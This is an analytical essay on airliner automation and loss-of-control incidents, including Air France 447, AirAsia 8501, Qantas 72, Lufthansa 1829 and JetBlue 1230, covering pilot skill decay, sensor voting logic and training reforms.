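where h is height, v is speed through the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If thrust only balances drag, this total stays constant, and the aircraft has to pay for any height it gains with speed. At a cruising speed of 460 knots, a quick climb of 3,000 feet would leave it with about 380 knots. Flight 447 lost even more, partly because the engines were at first set below the thrust needed for level flight.

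Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, including real cases. The BEA concluded that the crew had not learned this theory well enough to use it, and that it could have helped them greatly when they had no reliable speed readings. They needed to recognize that the climb was slowing the plane and that they had to descend.

The theory courses may even have misled the pilots. They gave equal weight to low-speed and high-speed stalls, and taught that buffet could signal either. On the A330, buffet occurs only near a low-speed stall, and the type never reached a high-speed buffet limit even in flight tests. A pilot who believes he is flying too fast will reduce thrust and raise the nose, which are the wrong actions near a stall. About 51 seconds after the stall warning began to sound continuously, the copilot at the controls said he had the impression that they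 had speed, and he moved the thrust levers to idle.

Crews on much less automated aircraft have made the same mistake. In December 1974, the pilots of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbed away from New York without switching on their pitot probe heaters. The probes iced over and the indicated speed rose to 405 knots. When the stall warning shook the control column, the crew took it for high-speed buffet and tried to slow down. The aircraft stalled near 25,000 feet and spiralled into the ground. The 727 had conventional controls, so the accident cannot be explained by pilots getting less hand-flying practice because of fly-by-wire.

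### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known account of how automation affects its operators, and it predates the A320. It considers the people who supervise automatic systems, especially in industrial process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a task because they regard people as unreliable. But designers cannot automate everything, so they leave operators the parts they do not know how to automate, and also ask them to watch the system and take over when it fails.

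Bainbridge thought this arrangement undermined the skills it depended on. Physical skills decline when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at controlling the process. Mental skills also decline, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop a good sense of how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Operators also cannot stay alert for long while monitoring a display where very little happens.

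She also argued that the first people to supervise an automatic system often still have the skills they learned by controlling the process by hand, but their successors will not. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

The captain of Flight 447 had flown the Caravelle, the A300 and the Boeing 737-200, which have conventional controls, before he moved permanently to fly-by-wire Airbuses. Both copilots had flown only fly-by-wire Airbuses at the airline. The older captain's manual flying skills may therefore have eroded, while the younger copilots may never have developed them.

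Bainbridge's argument explains why things are likely to go badly when pilots have to take over from the automation, but not how often they will have to. Fly-by-wire airliners have had far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Pilots may well be worse at handling an emergency by hand and still have fewer accidents, because they face such emergencies much less often. Her argument supports better training and better design of the takeover, but not a return to manual flight.

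### What simulator studies found

To test how much skill airline pilots lose, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 of them, chosen at random, to fly a runway approach by hand using only basic instruments (*Flying the Needles*, 2016). They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets and measured how far each aircraft strayed from the radio beams that mark the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flying school.

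Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and colleagues had found a related effect in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010). They measured how well pilots held the flight path in a simulator. They suspected that the usual measures of path-keeping could miss subtle differences in large aircraft, so they also analysed the pattern of the pilots' control movements. Pilots who had flown by hand very recently worked the controls differently from those who had not.

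These studies are good evidence that precise hand control fades without practice. It is less clear how much this matters, because an approach can be imprecise and still safe. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues studied a wider set of skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their performance, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

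The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does. Many made mistakes when they had to track the aircraft's position without a map display, decide what to do next on the route, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these abilities only if they stay mentally involved while the automatic systems fly.

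The results conflict less than they seem to. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in a large group of pilots, so they could detect a loss of precision that a grader would accept. Casner and colleagues compared several kinds of skill in a small group and found the more serious problems in thinking. Together, the studies suggest that lack of practice makes pilots' manual control somewhat less precise but does more harm to their ability to work out what the aircraft is doing.

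Flight 447 depended mainly on that second ability. The BEA's simulation showed that the crew could have survived the first moments without fine control. They needed to keep their inputs small, notice the climb and work out that the speed readings had failed. The loss of the speed readings had put the aircraft into alternate law, which did give the copilot one handling difficulty, because the stick worked differently in pitch and in roll, so the same hand had to use a different technique for each. None of the three studies tested this combination, or hand flying at cruising altitude.

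Surprise affects performance separately from loss of practice. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a Boeing 747-400 simulator: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Pilots could apparently pass every check by learning what to expect in the test.

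Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues tested stall recovery in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots practised the recovery in a moving simulator, then met one stall they expected and one they did not. When surprised, they had more difficulty following the steps they had just practised. Eroded skill cannot explain the difference, because the practice was so recent. The study was small, and it may understate the effect of a real emergency because nobody fears for their life in a simulator.

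### AirAsia 8501: a fault that kept coming back

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore stalled at high altitude and fell into the Karimata Strait, killing all 162 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the accident to a minor fault in the rudder travel limiter. This device, controlled by two flight augmentation computers, restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed.

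The airline's maintenance records listed 23 problems with the limiter during 2014, at decreasing intervals. The flight recorder held data from the 73 flights before the accident, and the fault occurred on 13 of them. On 19 December it triggered 22 warnings on two flights, and the airline's defect system logged them all as a single event.

Mechanics usually reset the computers, ran a self-test, which the system passed, and closed the case. Under the troubleshooting manual, they were to replace the limiter's electronic module if the problem persisted, but they never reached that step because each passed test seemed to show that they had solved the problem. Because the fault disappeared after every reset, it also did not meet the airline's definition of a repetitive defect, which was one that had come back within seven flights or three days and remained after three attempts at repair.

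The airline's technical log also missed some of the faults. The aircraft could print a list of the faults it had detected on each flight, but mechanics did not have to enter a repair in the log unless a pilot had reported the defect. On 23 December the aircraft recorded four limiter faults, and nobody entered any of them in the log. In its reliability report for November, the airline counted four reports of the problem and concluded that no further action was needed.

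After the accident, investigators found cracked solder on the electronic boards of both channels of the limiter. Repeated heating and cooling had fatigued the joints, making the electrical connection intermittent. Airbus had known about broken solder in this unit since 1993 and had improved the design twice, and the unit on the accident aircraft had both improvements. By the definition used earlier, this was a late-appearing failure of a known kind. But the fault was almost harmless in itself, because if both channels failed, the limiter stopped at its last setting and the autopilot continued to work.

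### From a reset to a stall

The captain of Flight 8501 had dealt with the same fault three days earlier. On 25 December he was about to leave Surabaya in the same aircraft when the warning appeared. An engineer came on board and reset the flight augmentation computers by pulling their circuit breakers, switches that cut their power. The captain asked whether he could do this himself if the warning came back. The engineer answered that he could reset them whenever the instruction appeared on the aircraft's warning display.

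During the accident flight, the warning came on four times in about 15 minutes. The first three times, the crew followed the displayed instructions and switched each computer off and on again with its button. Less than a minute after the fourth warning, the first computer lost power, and the second followed about 17 seconds later. The recorded data resembled that from 25 December, when the engineer had pulled the breakers on the ground, and KNKT concluded that a crew member had probably done the same in flight. Pushing a breaker back in restores power, but the computer's functions return only when the pilot also presses its button.

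Airbus did not list these computers among those that crews could reset with circuit breakers in flight. But its handbook told crews to fully understand the consequences before acting on any other computer, and KNKT thought a pilot could read this as permission. The captain had watched a reset on the ground and may have believed that he understood the consequences, but the autopilot was not engaged on the ground, so he would not have seen it disconnect.

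In the air, the loss of both computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, put the aircraft into alternate law and deflected the rudder two degrees to the left. The aircraft began to roll at six degrees per second. Neither pilot moved his stick for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was banked at 54 degrees. Investigators thought the copilot, who was flying, had probably been looking at something other than his attitude display.

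He first pulled the stick back almost as far as it would go, then pushed it right. The aircraft rolled back from a bank of 54 degrees to nine in about two seconds. He then pushed the stick hard left, and the aircraft banked again, to 53 degrees. KNKT suggested that the quick roll may have given him a false sense of rolling too far to the right. Meanwhile, the aircraft had begun to climb. When the stall warning first sounded, he responded correctly by moving the stick forward for about two seconds. The angle of attack fell and the warning stopped, but a second later he was pulling back again.

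The captain called "level" four times and then "pull down" four times. The second phrase contradicts itself, since a pilot pulls to go up and pushes to go down. The copilot then pulled harder. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute, pitched up to 45 degrees and slowed to a recorded 55 knots. It reached 38,500 feet, rolled past the vertical to 104 degrees and began to fall.

The pilots then managed to bring the wings level and the nose close to the horizon. To a pilot this attitude looks like normal flight, but the aircraft was still stalled. With the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly

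α = θ − γ

where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and γ is the angle of the flight path. At about 28,000 feet the nose was at zero degrees and the angle of attack was 41, so the aircraft was moving along a path about 41 degrees below the horizon. In training, the crew had always met the approach to a stall with the nose high. The stall warning and the buffet told them what was wrong, but the attitude display looked reassuring, and the cockpit had no display of angle of attack.

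By then the captain was pushing his stick forward. The two sticks on an Airbus do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The computers add the two inputs. At one point the captain was commanding 15 degrees forward and the copilot 16 degrees back, which almost cancelled out. The captain could have taken control by saying so and holding a button on his stick, which locks out the other stick after 40 seconds. He pressed it twice, for two seconds and five seconds, and the voice recorder picked up no call that he was taking control. A synthetic voice normally calls "DUAL INPUT" when both sticks move, but the stall warning had priority and silenced it.

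### What the second accident adds

Flight 447 had lost its speed readings to ice, but Flight 8501 still had valid speeds when its autopilot disconnected, and the weather did not affect it, so better probes would not have prevented the A320's crash. After the autopilot disconnected, both crews suddenly had to fly by hand in cruise without angle-of-attack protection. On each flight, the copilot pulled the nose up, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall that lasted until the aircraft hit the sea.

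This similarity makes it difficult to blame Flight 447 mainly on one airline's training or on the character of three pilots, because a different airline, in another country and with a different model of Airbus, had the same weakness. It came from a shared assumption among manufacturers, airlines and regulators that pilots would fly adequately by hand on the rare occasions when the protections were lost. Repairing the speed probes had removed one cause of such a loss, but the crew of Flight 8501 lost the protections in a different way when they tried to get rid of a nuisance warning.

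The crew's backgrounds also suggest that eroded skill is too simple an explanation. The captain had 20,537 hours and had flown fighters and taught students in the Indonesian Air Force, but this earlier hand-flying experience evidently did not guarantee a good response. The copilot had 2,247 hours and had joined AirAsia, his first airline, in December 2012, three and a half years after Flight 447.

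KNKT found that both pilots had trained in stall recovery, but they had practised it on the approach to a stall and never in a full one. The captain's A320 course had included stall recovery in alternate law and a demonstration at high altitude. He had also done upset recovery training on the Boeing 737, but neither pilot had done it on the A320. An upset is an unintended flight condition outside the normal range, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. The airline had an approved upset recovery course in its training manual but had not put it into practice, because Indonesia's regulator did not require it and Airbus still advised in its manual that fly-by-wire "eliminates the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained".

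Flight 8501 is therefore weaker evidence for the "never taught" explanation than Flight 447. The copilot knew the basic response to a stall warning well enough to make it once, but he could not keep it up while the aircraft rolled, the captain shouted confusing instructions and the alarms sounded. This fits the experiments on surprise, in which pilots struggled with steps they had practised shortly before.

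Two accidents are too few to estimate reliably how often crews will fail in this way. Many other crews have lost their autopilot and protections in cruise and landed safely, including the 13 that the BEA studied after Flight 447. The second accident does show that the danger was still there five years later.

### New training for stalls and upsets

Investigators had asked for better stall training after several accidents involving conventional aircraft. They made recommendations on stall recovery in simulators after a DC-8 crashed in 1996, and on stalls at high altitude after a Canadair regional jet crashed in 2004 and an MD-82 crashed in 2005. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, American investigators called for simulators that could reproduce full stalls.

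Air France began retraining its pilots in the summer of 2009. An extra simulator session covered unreliable airspeed at take-off and in cruise, hand flying at high altitude in alternate law, the approach to a stall, and landing without airspeed readings. Airbus recommended a similar session to its customers that September. The BEA later asked EASA to require regular practice in hand flying near the stall, including at high altitude, and to make sure training covered each control law. The BEA also recommended that training scenarios include real surprise.

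The stall recovery procedure also changed. At the time of the Flight 447 crash, pilots learned to lower the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the same time, while losing as little height as possible. This works when an aircraft is near the ground and has not yet stalled. But on airliners with engines below the wing, extra thrust tends to push the nose up, and at high altitude the engines can provide little extra thrust. Under the later procedure, pilots reduce the angle of attack first, even though the aircraft loses height.

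Regulators then made much of the new training compulsory. In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule that gave American airlines until March 2019 to begin training pilots in full stalls, recovery from upsets and flight without reliable airspeed, in suitable simulators. In Europe, airlines had to add upset prevention and recovery to their training from May 2016. Since December 2019, Europe's new airline pilots have also had to complete at least three hours of upset training in a real aircraft, where they can feel forces a simulator cannot reproduce. After Flight 8501, KNKT recommended mandatory upset recovery training and firmer procedures for taking over control, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*.

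These rules directly address the gap in the copilots' records on Flight 447. They will probably help less with surprise if airlines turn the new manoeuvres into exercises that pilots know in advance. In a later simulator study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had one group of pilots practise varied problems in an unpredictable order while another practised a predictable version. The first group did better in a surprise test afterwards. Varied practice therefore seems to transfer better, although the study was small and tested the pilots soon after training.

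The accident record offers only modest support so far. Airbus counts no fatal loss-of-control accidents among fly-by-wire airliners in the ten years to 2025, while Flights 447 and 8501 both crashed in the ten years before that. If the risk per flight had not changed and airlines had flown twice as many of these flights in the later decade, each accident would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the earlier decade, and the chance of both doing so would have been about 11 per cent. Counting a third accident, the A320 that XL Airways Germany lost in November 2008 during an improvised demonstration of the aircraft's protections, would lower this to about 4 per cent.

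The risk has therefore probably fallen, but training is only one possible reason. Airlines have also replaced the vulnerable probes and changed their procedures, and pilots have heard about Flight 447. A better test of training would compare how crews with different training handle real autopilot failures in cruise. Most of these failures end safely and never appear in accident statistics.

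## Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829: protections acting on false sensor data

The pilots of Flights 447 and 8501 stalled their aircraft after the computers had withdrawn the protection against stalling. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008 and Lufthansa Flight 1829 in 2014, the protection was still active, and false angle-of-attack readings caused it to push the nose down when neither aircraft was close to a stall. Both crews landed safely, but more than a hundred people were injured on the Qantas flight.

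### Two sudden dives over the Indian Ocean

On 7 October 2008, an A330 with 315 people on board was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. At 12:40 local time the autopilot disconnected. Over the next two minutes the pilots received both stall and overspeed warnings, and the speed and height on the captain's display fluctuated. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain flew by hand, using the standby instruments and the display on the other side of the cockpit.

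At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. According to *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the Australian investigators' final report, the drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve had serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats.

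A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### How two spikes passed the filter

An A330 has three air data units, which turn measurements from separate sets of sensors into values that other systems can use. At 12:40 unit 1 began to send some values with the label of a different quantity. These false values, or spikes, each lasted less than a second. The unit did not mark its false air data as invalid, and other systems treated them as real.

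For most quantities the flight control computers use the median of the three units, which would have ignored a single faulty one. Angle of attack is an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would follow them. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three readings to catch errors. The computers made this comparison 25 times a second and followed these rules:

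- If a reading differed from the median by more than a set amount for over one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed by too much, they stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with anything or limiting how far it could jump.
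- They then went back to the running average, with a limit on how fast it could change.

If one short spike started the hold and another was present when it ended 1.2 seconds later, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine. A single short spike did no harm because it was over before the hold ended, and a lasting fault did none because the computers rejected the unit after one second.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulations with a false reading of 50.6 degrees from sensor 1 and a correct one of 2.3 degrees from sensor 2:

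(50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26 degrees

At 26 degrees the wing would be deeply stalled, so the angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators four degrees nose-down, and a function that counters a nose-up tendency at high Mach numbers added six more. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the limit on the rate of change, which normally softens a false jump, slowed the return to the correct value. The command therefore lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

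A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers switch to alternate law and the angle-of-attack protection stops when the average of sensors 1 and 2 exceeds 30 degrees. Sensor 2 read 2.3 degrees, so a spike above 57.7 degrees on sensor 1 would have triggered the switch.

The second dive required at least four spikes and two hold periods. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other, and because they read the sensors at slightly different moments, they computed different elevator positions. These mismatches disabled functions in one computer after another until the aircraft went into alternate law. That ended the angle-of-attack protection during the second dive and left only the six-degree function.

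### A flaw that came from a repair

Airbus originally planned to use the A320's method, without the 1.2-second hold, on the A330 and A340. In December 1991, on an A340 test flight, the two right-hand sensors were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the method and added the hold. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest time an aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring, so they made the computers take a fresh reading when the hold ended. The redesign addressed the problem of two wrong sensors overriding a correct one, but it allowed a single faulty unit to make the aircraft pitch down.

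In its safety analysis, Airbus had listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and graded it hazardous. The only cause Airbus identified was false data from two units at once, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the method could handle them. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the air data unit, had not identified repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail.

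After the redesign, engineers tested the situation that had prompted it and repeated earlier tests to check for new problems. They had no reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the method, especially when it switched modes. Doing this would be impractical for a whole flight control system but much easier to justify for a small change to a critical function. European regulators told the investigators that they would not normally have looked closely at such a change and would generally have seen only the final design.

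By the end of 2009 the A330 and A340 fleet had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known dive of its kind. That is about 0.36 events per ten million hours, below the limit of one per ten million for a hazardous failure. The fleet therefore met its numerical target despite a serious design error in its software. The error had been present since the first aircraft entered service. It caused its first known harm about 16 years later, when an air data unit failed in an unusual way and two of the spikes in its data had the timing needed to trigger the error.

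### The fault that investigators could not explain

The same air data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier. On 12 September 2006, on a flight from Hong Kong to Perth, it produced about 30 minutes of false warnings without affecting the flight path. The crew eventually noticed a faint, flickering fault light and switched off the unit's air data. Mechanics realigned and tested the unit, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The ATSB knew of one other case, on a different Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. By then Airbus had issued a procedure for the fault. The crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

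The 2006 event was a chance to find both faults, but the ATSB thought there were good reasons not to investigate it further. The autopilot had stayed on, the controls had worked, and the problem had looked like a series of nuisance messages. As with AirAsia's rudder limiter, resetting the equipment cleared the fault, and a later test found nothing to repair.

Two of the three known events involved the same unit, one of more than 8,000 in service. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any unit failing twice in three events would have been about 1 in 2,700. This is strong evidence that something was unusual about that unit. The second affected unit had processor components from the same or neighbouring production batches, which also suggests a hardware weakness. But both units passed extensive tests, and the investigators never found a weak component.

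The ATSB also never established what triggered the fault. It judged a software bug, software corruption, a simple hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. A naval radio station near Learmonth had attracted public suspicion, but its signals at the aircraft's position were several orders of magnitude weaker than those the equipment had been tested to withstand. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but the ATSB had too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out, and could not practicably test the units at a suitable facility.

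Airbus could still fix the flight control software without knowing the cause. It removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects an angle-of-attack source with oscillating readings. It also reviewed how the computers processed the other values from the air data units and changed several of those methods. Northrop Grumman improved the unit's ability to detect its own transmission failures.

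### Two frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in the rain after a night on the ground. Its angle-of-attack sensors were small heated vanes that turn with the airflow. According to an Airbus analysis in the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, about eight minutes after take-off, near 19,500 feet and at -35°C. One stayed at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6.

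The readings were probably close to correct when the vanes froze. But the aircraft kept accelerating, so its true angle of attack fell. AlphaProt, the angle at which the protection begins, also falls as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675, AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, while the angle of attack used by the computers was still about 4.5 degrees.

The captain noticed the protection band on the speed scale rising unusually fast. The copilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft gain speed, then disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the nose down. These were reasonable responses to what looked like low speed, but disconnecting the autopilot let the protection take over immediately. With the autopilot on, the protection would not have acted until the measured angle of attack was a full degree above AlphaProt, whereas any excess was enough once it was off.

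Normally the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle of attack has fallen to AlphaProt. On this flight the measured angle could not fall, however far the nose dropped. The aircraft also gained speed as it descended, so AlphaProt fell further below the measured angle. The copilot pulled the stick three quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the nose still went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it. The aircraft was losing 4,000 feet a minute when the captain took over, about 45 seconds after the autopilot had gone off. He pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the dive began.

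While the protection is active, the stick position sets a target angle of attack, from AlphaProt with the stick released to a higher limit, AlphaMax, with it fully back. The captain had to hold the stick about two thirds back to stay level, presumably because this set a target equal to the frozen reading. AlphaMax falls as the Mach number rises. If it had fallen below the frozen reading, even the highest target would have been too low, and the nose would have kept dropping. In a later safety directive, EASA (2015) describes this worst case, in which full back stick may be unable to stop the dive.

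The computers calculated the angle from sensors 1 and 2 and used sensor 3 only to check them. About a minute after the dive began, sensor 3, the only one working, differed so much from the others that the computers rejected its air data unit.

### How the crew got out of normal law

The pilots confirmed their airspeed from the aircraft's attitude and thrust, but found no procedure for their situation in the handbook. They reset two computers without effect, then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The maintenance display listed a fault involving sensor 3, so the technicians suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, saw no improvement and switched it back on. Sensor 3 was correct, and the fault was listed because its readings disagreed with those of the other sensors.

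At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They advised the crew to switch off units 1 and 2 if the problem continued, and warned that this would put the aircraft into alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59. The flight control computers had already rejected unit 3, so they were left with one source of angle of attack and switched to alternate law. The protection stopped, and the captain no longer had to hold the stick back, which he had been doing for most of an hour. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

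The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with investigators present. They found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why two had frozen.

### Earlier blockages and the emergency directives

Angle-of-attack sensors had already frozen together in November 2008, on the A320 that XL Airways Germany lost near Perpignan. Water had entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it froze in sensors 1 and 2 at about 32,000 feet. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the protection. The frozen sensors did not register the growing angle of attack, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died. Albright (2016) also blames the lack of formal training and of a set test procedure. Frozen sensors can hide a stall if they stick at a low angle, or cause a false alarm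 if they stick at a high one.

A 2012 incident involving an A330 was more like the Lufthansa case. All of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving during a climb, the autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated as the Mach number rose. According to an American emergency directive reproduced in *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012), these sensors were fitted with conic plates. EASA (2012) issued an emergency procedure for A320-family aircraft with certain modifications. If full back stick did not stop a dive, the crew was to keep one air data unit on and turn off the other two. The Lufthansa pilots needed a similar instruction two years later, but their handbook did not contain one.

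The 2012 event also casts doubt on the estimate of less than one double failure in a billion hours. If the A330 and A340 fleet had flown 56 million hours by then, twice its total at the end of 2009, the chance of even one double failure at one per billion hours would have been less than 6 per cent. One event is weak evidence, and the estimate may not have covered sensors with conic plates. But sensors of the same design are also exposed to the same weather and washing, a more general reason to expect them to fail together.

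On 9 December 2014, EASA issued one emergency directive for the A320 family and another, *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), for the A330 and A340. Airlines had to add Airbus's new procedure to their flight manuals and inform crews before their next flight. If the protection activated wrongly, pilots were to turn off two of the three air data units. This deliberately put the aircraft into alternate law, the condition in which the crews of Flights 447 and 8501 had lost control. EASA's *Navigation* (2015) replaced the A320 family's emergency directive with one on changing the sensors.

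### Can a voting rule avoid both errors?

The computers on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights kept a protection active that worked against their pilots, whereas those on Flight 447 withdrew one that could have helped.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Airspeed | Angle of attack | Angle of attack |
| Source | Iced pitot probes | One air data unit | Two frozen sensors |
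| Computers' response | Withdrew protection | Two nose-down commands, then alternate law | Nose-down command until the crew forced alternate law |
| Harm | 228 deaths | At least 119 people injured | No injuries |

To keep the protection working on Flight 447, the computers would have needed a reliable Mach number as well as angle-of-attack data. AlphaProt depends on the Mach number, and iced probes make the measured value far too low. The computers would then have set AlphaProt too high, and the wing might have stalled before the protection acted.

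No rule that uses only the three readings can avoid both errors. Suppose one sensor gives 2 degrees and the other two give 4.5. Either one sensor has failed and the true angle is 4.5, or two have failed and it is 2. The readings are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. A rule that withdraws protection whenever the sensors disagree would let one faulty sensor remove it, and would do nothing when all the sensors freeze at similar values.

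A majority vote is still a good choice if sensors fail independently. If, for illustration, each of three sensors has a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment, the chance that exactly one is wrong is about 3 in 100,000, and the chance that two are wrong is about 3 in 10 billion. The majority would then be wrong in only about one disagreement in 100,000. If there were also a one-in-ten-million chance that ice disables two sensors together, the majority would be wrong in about one disagreement in 300, although the sensors would still almost always work.

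A plain median would have prevented the Qantas dives, because the two healthy units agreed. It would have made little difference to the Lufthansa flight. With sensor 3 reading lower than the others, the median would have been 4.2 degrees, which was exactly AlphaProt when the copilot disconnected the autopilot. A slight increase in speed would have triggered the protection anyway.

Computers can detect false readings better if they also use data from outside the vote. The ATSB mentions limits on how fast each reading may change and comparisons between pitch and angle of attack. The formula applied earlier to Flight 8501, α = θ − γ, allows such a comparison for the Lufthansa flight. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. At about 420 knots, a reasonable estimate of its speed, the flight path was about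 5.4 degrees below the horizon. The angle of attack was therefore about -3.5 + 5.4, or roughly 2 degrees, less than half the frozen value. A check for readings that stay constant while the aircraft turns and accelerates could have detected the fault even earlier, since the vanes had been stuck for about seven minutes before the dive.

These checks have weaknesses. Rising or sinking air distorts the calculation, and the speed it needs comes from probes that can also ice up. A healthy vane may hardly move in smooth cruise, so a strict test for constant readings would reject it. Each added check also makes the software more complicated, and the 1991 redesign, though a sensible repair, introduced a new fault.

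A firm pull on the stick does not show whether the protection is wrong either. The Lufthansa captain pulled hard because the protection was wrong, and the copilot of Flight 447 pulled into a stall because he had misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Letting a firm pull always override the protection would have helped on the Lufthansa flight, but it would leave a pilot who makes the copilot's mistake unprotected. A separate off switch would at least require a deliberate decision. It would not have helped the Qantas captain during the 1.8 seconds of the first command, but it could have spared the Lufthansa crew most of an hour of working against the protection.

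Whether to keep or withdraw protection therefore depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. The accidents described here support keeping it unless there is good evidence that its data are false. The Qantas and Lufthansa dives began high up, and both crews recovered. The dives began high partly because of how the systems were designed. Some of the A330's nose-down functions do not operate at low speed or act only after a delay near the ground, and on the Lufthansa flight AlphaProt fell to the frozen reading only because the aircraft had accelerated. Real losses of speed can happen much lower. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that they were losing speed until the protection activated, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection on Approach* (2014). The aircraft was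 undamaged.

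## JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall of 2025

The fault on JetBlue Flight 1230 seems to have arisen inside a flight control computer, whereas on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights the computers acted on false data from other equipment. The A320 had been in airline service for 37 years and this aircraft dated from 2005, but Airbus came to suspect a recent software update installed on about 6,000 aircraft.

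### A five-second dive

On 30 October 2025, the A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf between Mexico and Florida, in smooth air and clear weather, when the nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The descent lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice based on American information. The autopilot stayed on throughout, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

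The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in January 2026 that 22 people had minor injuries, including 18 passengers and four flight attendants. This is the figure to use, because the lower ones date from earlier in the inquiry. It appears on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people were taken to hospital, and the NTSB's first notice listed ten injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

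A loss of 100 feet is enough to injure people. Anyone without a seat belt leaves the seat once the aircraft accelerates downwards faster than gravity, and free fall covers only 16 feet in the first second. Some accounts gave a much larger drop, such as the 14,500 feet in five minutes quoted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an email thread among safety engineers. That is 2,900 feet a minute, an ordinary rate of descent for an airliner, and a reply in the thread treated it as a separate descent after the upset.

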